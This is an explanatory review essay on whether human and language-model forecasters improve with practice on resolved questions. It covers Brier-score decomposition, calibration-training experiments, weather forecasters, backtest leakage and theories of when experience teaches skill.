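# Does forecasting skill in humans and models improve with practice on resolved questions?

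## What it means to get better at forecasting, and how it is measured

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as whether a prime minister will leave office before a given date. When the date passes, the question resolves and anyone can score the forecast. People make these forecasts in tournaments and on prediction markets, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make them too. Regular forecasters see how many of their questions turn out, so we would expect their accuracy to improve with practice, as most skills do.

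Researchers disagree about whether forecasting skill improves with practice, and the evidence conflicts even within one set of data. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments and attributed better accuracy to both practice and a training module of less than an hour. Yet in the same tournaments, forecasters who had competed in an earlier year did not score significantly better than newcomers. The effect of practice is hard to isolate in language models because so much else changes between scores. A newer model's training text includes more recent news, and sometimes the answer itself. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from interpreting the same improvement in a score differently.

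### The Brier score and its parts

Most of this research uses the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. Then average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

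Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second part, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% lacks the property, since 55% and 95% then earn the same credit. Even a proper scoring rule guarantees this incentive only for forecasters who want a low average score, not for those who want first prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to shaping the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each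 one.

A single average mixes two abilities. To separate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability, so that group k holds nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, of which a share rₖ came true. Let r be the share of all the events that happened. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, write the split as

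Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − rₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(rₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first term is calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which many papers call "resolution". It is subtracted from the score because it measures how well the forecaster separated likelier events from less likely ones. The last term is the uncertainty of the events, which is a property of the questions. Mellers and colleagues give the example that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

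A forecaster who says 90% for a series of events that happen 70% of the time has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Of that, 0.04 is calibration error (the square of 0.9 − 0.7) and 0.21 is the uncertainty of the events. Discrimination is zero because every event got the same forecast. If the forecaster notices the misses and moves to 70%, the expected score falls to 0.21. This improvement helps people who act on the forecasts, but the forecaster is no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

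Suppose the same forecaster then discovers that half of the events are of a kind that happens 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that happens 50% of the time. Forecasting 90% and 50% accordingly lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17. This gain of another 0.04 comes entirely from discrimination, but on a leaderboard it looks identical to the first gain. The forecaster could achieve the first gain just by tallying how often their own 90% forecasts came true, but that tally wouldn't show which events belong in which half.

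Calibration alone is therefore a poor test of skill. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecast testing, gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and lower is better. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated, but their forecast is plainly more useful. It also has the lower Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

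Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Your Own Research* that training a language model on resolved questions, from a set of more than 2,100, improved its calibration by 30–40%. That figure doesn't show whether the model also improved at discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Mellers and colleagues belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a university team that from 2011 ran experiments in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They found that superforecasters, the top 2% of the first year's participants, owed much of their second-year accuracy to discrimination.

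### One improvement on five scales

Scores from different studies often can't be compared directly. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no question counts the same miss twice and scores range from 0 to 2. The Good Judgment Project used this version, so a 90% forecast scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it did not. Papers on language models use different scales. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, uses a range from 0 to 1. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of AI agents that run for weeks, sums over yes and no and then converts the result to a skill score. Higher skill scores are better, and zero means the forecaster did no better than someone who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes".

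*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents by replaying the news day by day, also reports a "skill score", but calculates it by subtracting the summed error from 1. Abstaining then earns 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer earns −1. ForecastBench, a running public comparison of models and people, has switched its main measure to the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. The forecaster who moved from 90% to 70%, with the remaining probability on "no", would score as follows.

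| Score | Better is | Saying 90% | Saying 70% | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 0 to 1 | lower | 0.25 | 0.21 | *AIA Forecaster* |
| Brier, 0 to 2 | lower | 0.50 | 0.42 | Mellers and colleagues |
| Skill against the base rate | higher | −0.19 | 0 | *ReLiveGym* |
| 1 minus summed error | higher | 0.50 | 0.58 | Goel and colleagues |
| Brier Index | higher | 50% | 54% | Kučinskas and colleagues |

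### What else can raise a score

Instruction is an obvious alternative to practice as an explanation for improvement. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to take a module of about 45 minutes on probability at the start of the year. Trained and untrained forecasters drew on the same pool of questions and could see the same outcomes, so the gap between the groups measures the effect of instruction. Learning from outcomes has to be measured separately, by tracking improvement over time among untrained forecasters or, better, by comparing people who see how their questions turned out with people randomly assigned not to see the results.

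Effort is harder to control for, because people choose how hard to work. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of regular teams made 1.6. When Mellers and colleagues added the number of forecasts and the date of the first one to their regressions, the effects of training and teamwork remained. This is a reasonable check for treatments that were randomly assigned. It would be less informative about practice, because people who keep forecasting may have been good to begin with. A stronger design would give everyone the same workload and vary only the feedback.

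A group's average also improves when its weaker members leave. Only 7% of participants dropped out during the first tournament year and 3% during the second, but more left between the years. The first year began with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, of whom 86% were returning, so more than a third of the original group had left. Comparing each person with their own earlier results avoids this problem. Selecting the top scorers creates another, because some of them were lucky. Measuring how much of their lead was skill requires questions that resolve after the selection.

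Brier scores also depend on which questions are asked. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out that forecasters who choose their own questions can lower their scores by picking easier ones. The mix of questions matters just as much for models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, but a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored about 0.216, which is much closer to the models' results. One of the four, Opus 4.1, scored 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports. That difference is far larger than 0.009, the largest gap the study reports between two Claude models on the same questions, so a change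 of topics could easily be mistaken for learning.

The usual remedy in human tournaments is to standardise scores by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered the question and dividing by the spread of those scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) accordingly treats skill as consistently strong performance relative to other forecasters. Standardising can hide the effect of practice, because if everyone improves equally, nobody's standardised score changes. Detecting improvement across the whole group requires a comparison with people who have not practised, such as newcomers who answer the same questions as veterans.

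ForecastBench instead subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from forecasters' scores, which allows comparisons between forecasters who answered no questions in common. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters answered one fixed set in mid-2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on the adjustment. The company sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the ranking, but the objection is fair. A paired comparison is safer when both sides can answer the same questions.

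Forecasts also improve as the event approaches. In the first tournament year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 (on the 0 to 2 scale) in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last. The following year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Much of this improvement comes from more recent news, which forecasters can use without knowing how earlier questions resolved. A fair test of practice compares forecasts made the same length of time before resolution and with access to the same news.

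### Past events as a stand-in for the future

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives enormous amounts of text and predicts each fragment of a word from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model lacks information about later events unless someone supplies it, for example through a search tool.

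In a backtest, the researcher asks a model to forecast events that have already happened but came after its training cutoff. For example, a model with a December cutoff can be asked about events of the following March. The researcher can score these forecasts at once, whereas live testing is slow because the researcher has to wait for the questions to resolve. Goel and colleagues ran a backtest with 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026, and let the agents search only articles published by the simulated day.

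A backtest is sound only if no information about the outcome reaches the model, and such leakage is hard to prevent. Search engines' date filters let through pages that were edited later. A question's inclusion in a backtest can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved yes before 2026. Models' stated training cutoffs are also approximate. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a mid-November meeting when a prompt told it that its cutoff was a month later, although it may have guessed the date from earlier reports.

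Even a slight leak of the outcome distorts a squared-error score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a leak that moves a forecast halfway to the true outcome cuts the squared error to a quarter, giving three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The paper also shows that the standard check, comparing scores before and after a model's cutoff, is unreliable. Models' legitimate knowledge of the months around the cutoff goes stale, so forecasts without leakage also get worse over time in much the same pattern. Four of five leading models failed a check of this kind on questions that all resolved after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorised the answers.

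Training a model on resolved questions, so that its higher-scoring forecasts become more likely, raises the problem of fresher news again. As Paleka and colleagues note, the outcomes used in training are themselves information about the period, so a model may do better on related questions because it has absorbed what happened. The trained model should therefore be compared with its own base model, the same network before that training, on new questions and with the same access to news. This also rules out a stronger base model as the cause of any improvement. The scoring of unusable answers needs checking too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two training rules, one that scores an unreadable answer as 1.0, the worst possible, and another that scores it as 0.25. Under the harsher rule, a model can improve its average score merely by learning to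 state a number.

Some people think human forecasters improve with practice when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for meteorologists. Others think world events are too varied and resolve too slowly to teach forecasters much. Some researchers expect models to gain real forecasting skill from training on large numbers of resolved questions, while others attribute most of the gains to better base models.

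## The view that practice with quick feedback builds skill

People who think forecasting improves with practice often compare it to exercise or sport. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from a consultancy that began inside the British government, describes calibration as trainable "like physical fitness", through habit, feedback and repetition. On this view, most people forecast badly because they never see their results. For example, a manager who calls project after project "likely" to finish on time seldom counts how many did, so she doesn't find out that it was only about half.

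The remedy is to write down a probability, check the answer soon afterward, and repeat this many times. Trivia questions are convenient because anyone can look up the answers. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a practitioner's account, describes an exercise that takes people through hundreds of questions in a few hours. A trainee who is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure can discover this in an afternoon and correct for it.

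On this view, people get better at forecasting when they practice under good conditions, such as making many similar forecasts and seeing each result within days. It doesn't imply that a pundit will improve after 30 years of making vague predictions that nobody scores.

### What good practice requires

The psychologist Anders Ericsson gave the best-known account of how practice builds skill. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer compared violinists at a Berlin music academy. They argued that the best players had spent more hours in deliberate practice, which means work designed to improve performance, as opposed to playing for pleasure or for an audience. In deliberate practice, the learner must understand the task, and it must suit their current level. They must repeat the same or similar tasks, try to improve, and get immediate, informative feedback. Ideally, a teacher chooses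 the exercises.

Forecasting can meet most of these conditions. The task is clear, the Brier score measures success, and a motivated person can make new forecasts every day. Feedback comes the next day for a rain forecast and within a week for a football forecast, but many geopolitical questions take months to resolve.

The harder condition is that feedback should be informative. A violinist can hear that a note was wrong, but a forecaster who gave 70% to an event that didn't happen may have made no mistake, because that should happen three times in ten. Mistakes show up only across many forecasts. If a trainee says 80% but is right 65% of the time, she will get about 13 of 20 such forecasts right instead of 16, which could well be bad luck. Over 200 forecasts she will get about 130 right instead of 160, a gap too large to plausibly blame on luck. This is why laboratory training relies on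 large batches of questions, and why what the learner sees afterwards matters so much.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback tells people only what happened. Performance feedback summarises how good their judgments were, for example with a graph that plots their stated probabilities against how often they were right. Environmental feedback, which is instruction rather than practice, gives people information about the subject itself, such as telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia.

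### Most of the gain comes at once

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran two classic experiments with 24 people in all. In the longer one, people completed 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions, choosing an answer to each and giving a probability that it was right. After each session, they received a calibration graph and several scores and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes, which is about as close to personal coaching as forecasting research gets.

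In one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two experiments, participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The later sessions, which covered some 2,000 questions, added very little. The researchers saw the same pattern in the other experiment, where they cut the training to three sessions. Discrimination didn't improve, which isn't surprising because the researchers never told participants the correct answers. Participants could therefore learn about their own overconfidence but not about the questions.

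In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had subjects forecast 55 upcoming college football games in each of four weekly sessions. Subjects who got calibration feedback became better calibrated and stopped giving probabilities that were too high. This improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions. Feedback about discrimination, or how well subjects separated likely winners from likely losers, helped no more than a list of results, which did very little.

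The football experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether a list of results is better than no feedback. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, included such a group. They showed people ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and asked them to forecast the next year's figure. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten countries and got no feedback for the other ten. The comparison group never saw results. After removing outliers, Niu and Harvey analysed data from 87 people.

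Both groups overestimated inflation, by an average of 0.22 percentage points with feedback and 0.38 without. The difference persisted after the feedback stopped. This suggests that people had learned something, since if they had only been trying harder while someone was checking, the effect should have faded when the checking ended. In a larger experiment with 388 people, Niu and Harvey varied how often feedback came. People who received it twice in ten forecasts corrected their bias as much as those who received it every time.

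But less bias didn't make the forecasts more accurate. In the smaller experiment, the average size of the error was 0.88 points in both groups, because the forecasts of those who saw results also became more erratic. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made the figures look more volatile, and that people imitated this volatility in their forecasts.

The fall in bias has another possible explanation. Inflation went down that year in 14 of the 20 countries, so people who saw some of the results may have learned that it was a year of falling inflation, which is knowledge about the period rather than forecasting skill. Niu and Harvey reply that forecasts did not drift downwards as the feedback accumulated. This is only partly convincing, because they also found that one or two results were enough, and people who learned about the trend from the first couple of countries would not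 have shown a gradual drift.

A gain that arrives all at once fits poorly with the comparison to sport, since a tennis backhand improves over many lessons. People seem instead to have been told something useful, that they were too confident, and acted on it. *Categorical Confidence*, a report on another attempt to correct overconfidence, raises the possibility that successful feedback procedures in general gave people hints about how to change their numbers without improving their sense of how much they knew.

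Evidence for this interpretation comes from *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight researchers and assistants, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence. All eight were underconfident, by seven percentage points on average, while untrained people were overconfident by six. The eight seem to have known that people are usually overconfident and then overcorrected. If reading about a bias can move people's probabilities that far, a first calibration graph may work in much the same way, while also showing the size of the error.

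### Which feedback helps, and with what

Forecasters may learn little from results alone because they can't tell from a result what to change. Niu and Harvey trace this explanation to work by Todd and Hammond in the 1960s. Suppose a teacher predicts exam grades from past marks and attendance, and one prediction turns out too high. The teacher can't tell from this whether to put less weight on marks or more on attendance, or whether the student was just ill on the day of the exam.

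In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) compared feedback on results alone with fuller feedback over four weeks of real trading. They randomly divided 68 business students in Ankara into three groups. Each week the students gave probabilities for six ranges of price change in 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange. Afterward, one group saw only the new prices, and another saw each stock's price change next to their own forecasts. The third group also received their Brier scores and details of their calibration. Only this group had a significantly better Brier score in the final week than in the first. Its median fell from 0.887 to 0.818 on the 0 to 2 scale, while the median for the group that saw only prices rose from 0.873 to 0.882.

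This suggests that detailed feedback helps, but the market changed a great deal from week to week. In the second week, all three groups scored about 1.2, far worse than at the start. A mechanical rule that copied the previous week's frequencies also did badly in the middle two weeks and recovered in the last, when it scored 0.811, slightly better than the students with the most feedback. After a month of practice on real prices, those students scored only slightly better than the 0.833 they would have got by giving every range the same probability.

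In *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations elicited from forecasters*, Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes tested feedback on single-number forecasts, to which calibration and discrimination don't apply. They showed 105 engineering students who had already studied forecasting graphs of 16 quarterly business and economic series. Each student forecast the final year of eight series without feedback. For the other eight, the student forecast an earlier year, saw the outcome and the errors, repeated this for the next two years, and then forecast the final year. By then the students had the same data for both sets of series, so more recent information can't explain any difference.

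The training reduced the error by 3.8% in the typical series. Students whose feedback showed whether each forecast was too high or too low improved by 4.9%. Those who saw only the size of their errors improved by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that people can learn how to correct an error from its direction. That is plausible and agrees with Todd and Hammond, but a gap of one percentage point is weak evidence for it. The gains were larger for noisy series, and forecasts of seasonal series got about 4% worse, although that change was not statistically significant.

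The students practised on the same series they were tested on, so they may have learned how one company's sales behave without becoming better at forecasting anything else. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that working forecasters usually get feedback across many series at once, not three times in a row on a single one.

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) provides the clearest evidence that calibration and discrimination need different kinds of training. In the study, 84 psychology students who knew little about art looked at slides of artworks and gave a probability that each work came from the later of two periods. They judged 100 slides, had a 45-minute break for training and then judged 100 new ones. During the break, 29 students each got a calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another 30 heard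 a half-hour lecture on the four periods and took a short quiz. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The results for the harder half of the slides were as follows.

| Training | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Brier score, 0 to 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration graph and advice | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
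| None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The graph nearly halved overconfidence, with little change in discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination by 70% but did not reduce overconfidence. On the easier slides, overconfidence rose from 4 to 11 points after the lecture, perhaps because students overestimated how much they had learned. Because the lecture was instruction, the gain in discrimination is not evidence that people learn by practising.

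The benefit of the calibration graph is also uncertain, because the improvement in Brier score was not significantly larger than in the group with no training. A student who answered 50% to every hard slide would have scored 0.25, better than the 0.259 that students achieved after seeing their graphs. Niu and Harvey found something similar when they asked people how likely each inflation forecast was to fall within 20% of the true figure. Feedback improved the Brier score for these judgments from 0.35 to 0.29, but people would still have done better by always saying 50%. Feedback generally lowered their confidence but didn't help them tell which countries were hard to forecast.

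Baranski and Petrusic asked people to make fine perceptual comparisons and told them after each trial how they had done. On difficult comparisons, this feedback improved people's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones (discrimination). Perceptual tasks present nearly the same problem hundreds of times, so each result bears directly on the next judgment. Forecasting questions are rarely this similar outside fields like weather.

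### From trivia to real forecasts

People who sell or recommend calibration training usually want it to improve decisions at work rather than quiz scores. It can do that only if the skill lasts and carries over to other subjects.

The improvement from training seems to last for at least some months. In the follow-up with 500 questions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested 15 people they had trained. Most had finished training three to six months earlier, and some had finished a year earlier. The trained people's calibration error was less than half that of 12 untrained people (0.0055 compared with 0.0118). They claimed to be certain on about 10% of the questions and were wrong on 4% of those, while the untrained people claimed certainty on 22% and were wrong on 15% of those.

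Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cautioned that the trained group may just have been lucky. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so everyone looks well calibrated at some level of difficulty, where these errors cancel out. The new test happened to be about as hard as the training questions. When the questions became easier, trained people raised their confidence by only 30% as much as they should have and untrained people by 37%, a difference that was not significant. Training had lowered people's confidence to a level that suited one kind of test, but had not made them better at recognising an easy question.

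It is therefore unsurprising that the original training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Other experiments that Niu and Harvey review suggest that similarity between questions matters. In one, feedback removed people's overconfidence about which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. In another, feedback reduced underconfidence on easy questions about the sizes of European cities or countries but had no effect on questions about unrelated subjects. The one exception to this pattern in their review had only ten people in each group. People probably learn little from individual answers in a trivia quiz that covers subjects as different as rivers and composers, so a summary of their performance is especially useful there.

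*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether calibration training in one subject carries over to another, using 54 students and recent graduates of an Australian petroleum school. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 80% sure contained the true number. About half then received by email a personal calibration graph and advice, mostly to give wider ranges. Everyone then took another general-knowledge test and a petroleum engineering test, each with 20 questions.

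After one email of training, the share of participants' ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge, still well short of 80%. On petroleum engineering, the trained group did no better than the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues point out that the trained group's 50% on engineering was still above its own starting score of 42%, while the untrained group's scores did not change significantly. On this reading, about half of the improvement carried over to engineering.

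The comparison between groups deserves more weight, because an engineering test may suit engineers better than a quiz does. But the groups were not equivalent. The researchers matched them on their first scores instead of assigning people at random, and later moved two people who had failed a quiz on the training material into the untrained group. Also, 72% of the untrained group had previously studied calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, which could have hidden some transfer. The experiment is too small to show whether there was partial transfer or none, but it gives good reason to doubt that transfer was complete.

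None of the petroleum engineering or general knowledge questions were about the future. A typical engineering question was how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal. To forecast whether a drilling project will finish on time, an engineer also has to find relevant information, estimate how often similar projects have finished late and allow for events that nobody has thought of. Trivia offers no practice at any of this. At most, we can reasonably expect trivia training to stop people from saying 95% when they should say 75%. That would help someone who is badly overconfident, but there is little evidence that it improves real forecasts.

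### Were the experiments too short?

The tasks in most of these studies are brief and repetitive. Stone and Opel's students had 12 seconds for each slide. Petropoulos and colleagues hid the exact figures in their graphs so that participants couldn't analyse them in a spreadsheet. Chang and colleagues object that earlier research relied too heavily on students with little reason to master the task. They also say that one-off experiments give people few opportunities to learn, and can't show whether a gain will last or whether the experiment only briefly prompted better thinking.

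The objection weakens the case for practice because repetition makes a simple correction look more valuable than it would be elsewhere. If all the questions are about equally hard, lowering every probability by ten points works well, but the same habit would make forecasts worse on a set of easy questions. However, the experiments also gave people almost no chance to improve at the slower parts of forecasting, such as looking for evidence or revising a forecast as news comes in, so an hour of training that fails to improve discrimination is weak evidence about what five years might do. The geopolitical tournaments lasted much longer and used questions about real events, and weather forecasters have been practising for longer still.

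### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting is the standard example of success, and perhaps the job that best fits Ericsson's conditions. The US National Weather Service began publishing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), a review by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler. A meteorologist who makes one such forecast a day will have more than 1,800 scored forecasts after five years, all about the same kind of event and often for the same place. Each outcome is clear and known within a day or so.

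In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research up to 1980. They judged weather forecasters to be "quite well calibrated" and noted that these forecasters typically had several years of experience in assessing probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, carried out three experiments with forecasters at four US weather offices, rather than with students answering quizzes.

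Good calibration among experienced forecasters doesn't show that experience produced it. Meteorologists have scientific training that most people lack, and those who forecast badly may move to other work. They also have help from computers. By 1984 the National Weather Service was using statistical procedures to produce probability forecasts. If the computer's forecasts are well calibrated, a new recruit who copies them will be well calibrated from the first day. If the computer's forecasts improve over the next ten years, the recruit's discrimination will improve too, even if the recruit learns nothing.

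To separate the effect of practice from that of better computer guidance, researchers would have to follow the same forecasters over time, score each one against the guidance for the same days, and see whether the forecaster's lead grows with experience. Everyone can see the guidance, so only the forecaster's own judgment can account for the lead. A growing lead would therefore be strong evidence for practice, much stronger than steady improvement in published forecasts.

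Murphy and Daan (1984) examined feedback more directly in *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts*, which compared the first and second years of a forecasting field experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. Önkal and Muradoğlu cite this study and a related one from 1985 as evidence that calibration feedback works for weather forecasters. This evidence is stronger than another result with students would be, because the forecasters were professionals making real forecasts over a long period.

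However, forecasters in their second year have had another year of experience as well as feedback, and the weather may have been easier or harder to predict. The laboratory results suggest that a single report on the first year's errors could have produced much of the gain in calibration, with daily repetition contributing less. A weather service could test this by giving calibration reports to a randomly chosen half of its forecasters for a year. Both halves would still see whether it rained, so if the half without reports improved relative to the computer guidance, something other than the reports must have caused the improvement.

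## The view that experience with world events teaches little

Unlike a weather forecaster, an analyst who follows one country's politics may see only a handful of changes of government in a career, each with its own causes. Many psychologists doubt that such an analyst learns much about forecasting from watching events, however long they do it.

Proponents of this view argue that people can learn to predict something only if certain cues regularly accompany the outcome and they find out promptly and clearly whether their predictions were right. World events often meet neither condition. Analysts still gain experience, and experience feels like learning, so their confidence grows while their accuracy stays about the same. On this view, a veteran may be a worse guide than a newcomer because she is no more accurate but sounds more certain.

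### Are there regularities to learn?

The best-known account of when experience produces skill is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two main conditions. The environment must have "high validity", meaning stable links between cues that people can observe and what happens next. People must also have the chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

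Both conditions follow if intuition is recognition. A fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse because he has seen similar signs before. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They couldn't explain how at first, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, they described cues, some of which were new to the medical literature. Share prices offer no such cues, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

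Chance alone doesn't prevent learning. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment because the odds are stable, so a player who learns to recognise good bets will win more over time despite losing many hands. Sceptics therefore have to show that the cues in world politics are weak or unstable, not just that the future is uncertain.

Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts, like forecasts of share prices, have practically no validity. They argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. This is a good argument against forecasting politics decades ahead, but it is much weaker against forecasting whether a prime minister will resign by June, when the forecaster already knows who holds power and how large their majority is.

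The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein suggest that this is also true of intelligence analysts and finance professionals, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and very little on their long-term ones. Success with short-term judgments can then give them unjustified confidence in their long-term ones.

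### Outcomes that teach the wrong lesson

Even where there are regularities, the outcomes people see may mislead them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments "wicked". *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes them as having poor, misleading or missing feedback. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects each outcome to the judgment it bears on. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, Hogarth gives a meteorologist as an example of someone in a kind environment.

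One of his wicked cases is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he carried the disease from one to the next on his hands. Because his predictions kept coming true, more practice could only have made him more confident.

Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the cases someone has learned from match the cases they now have to predict, apart from random noise. They call it wicked if the two sets differ systematically, perhaps because some past cases are missing or because the world has changed. A noisy environment can therefore be kind and still be very hard to predict. Practice on more cases will average out noise, but it won't correct a systematic mismatch. World politics has both problems. An analyst who studied wars between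 states during the Cold War may have learned some things that stopped being true in 1991.

Experience may teach little because people often see outcomes only for the choices they made. An employer sees how the people she hired perform but never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth analysed this problem in a 1978 paper on why confidence survives poor judgment, and summarised the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981).

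Suppose that 70 out of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and that the employer's judgment of applicants is worthless. She hires 20, and about 14 of them do well because most applicants would have. If good training then helps three of the other six do well, her record is 17 out of 20, and she will probably conclude that she is an excellent judge of character. To find out otherwise, she would have to hire some of the 80 people she turned down, about 56 of whom would also have done well. Einhorn and Hogarth formally modeled factors like these and found that people would become and remain confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

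Knowing about the problem may not be enough to solve it. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. Their larger tips seem to prove him right. He could test his belief by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the test will cost him tips, so he may reasonably decide not to run it.

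This part of the argument applies much more to people who make decisions than to people who only make forecasts. Someone who forecasts whether a prime minister will resign learns the answer whatever probability she gave, and her forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The problem returns when governments act on forecasts. If no attack comes after an adviser warns of one and the government reinforces the border, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct.

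Public outcomes can still mislead forecasters who don't keep count. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that people tend to remember how many times something happened rather than the share of opportunities in which it happened, because knowing the share also requires noticing when nothing happened. An analyst might remember four coups that followed food riots and forget dozens of food riots that weren't followed by a coup. She would then overestimate the probability of a coup after the next food riot.

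### Outcome feedback on noisy tasks

Psychologists have tested how people learn from noisy feedback by having them predict a number from several cues. In a typical task, the participant sees a student's past grades, coursework marks and absences, predicts the student's exam result, sees the true result, and moves on to the next student. The experimenter generates the results from the cues by a fixed rule and adds random error. This task is easier than predicting world politics in one important respect, because there is a rule to find and it never changes.

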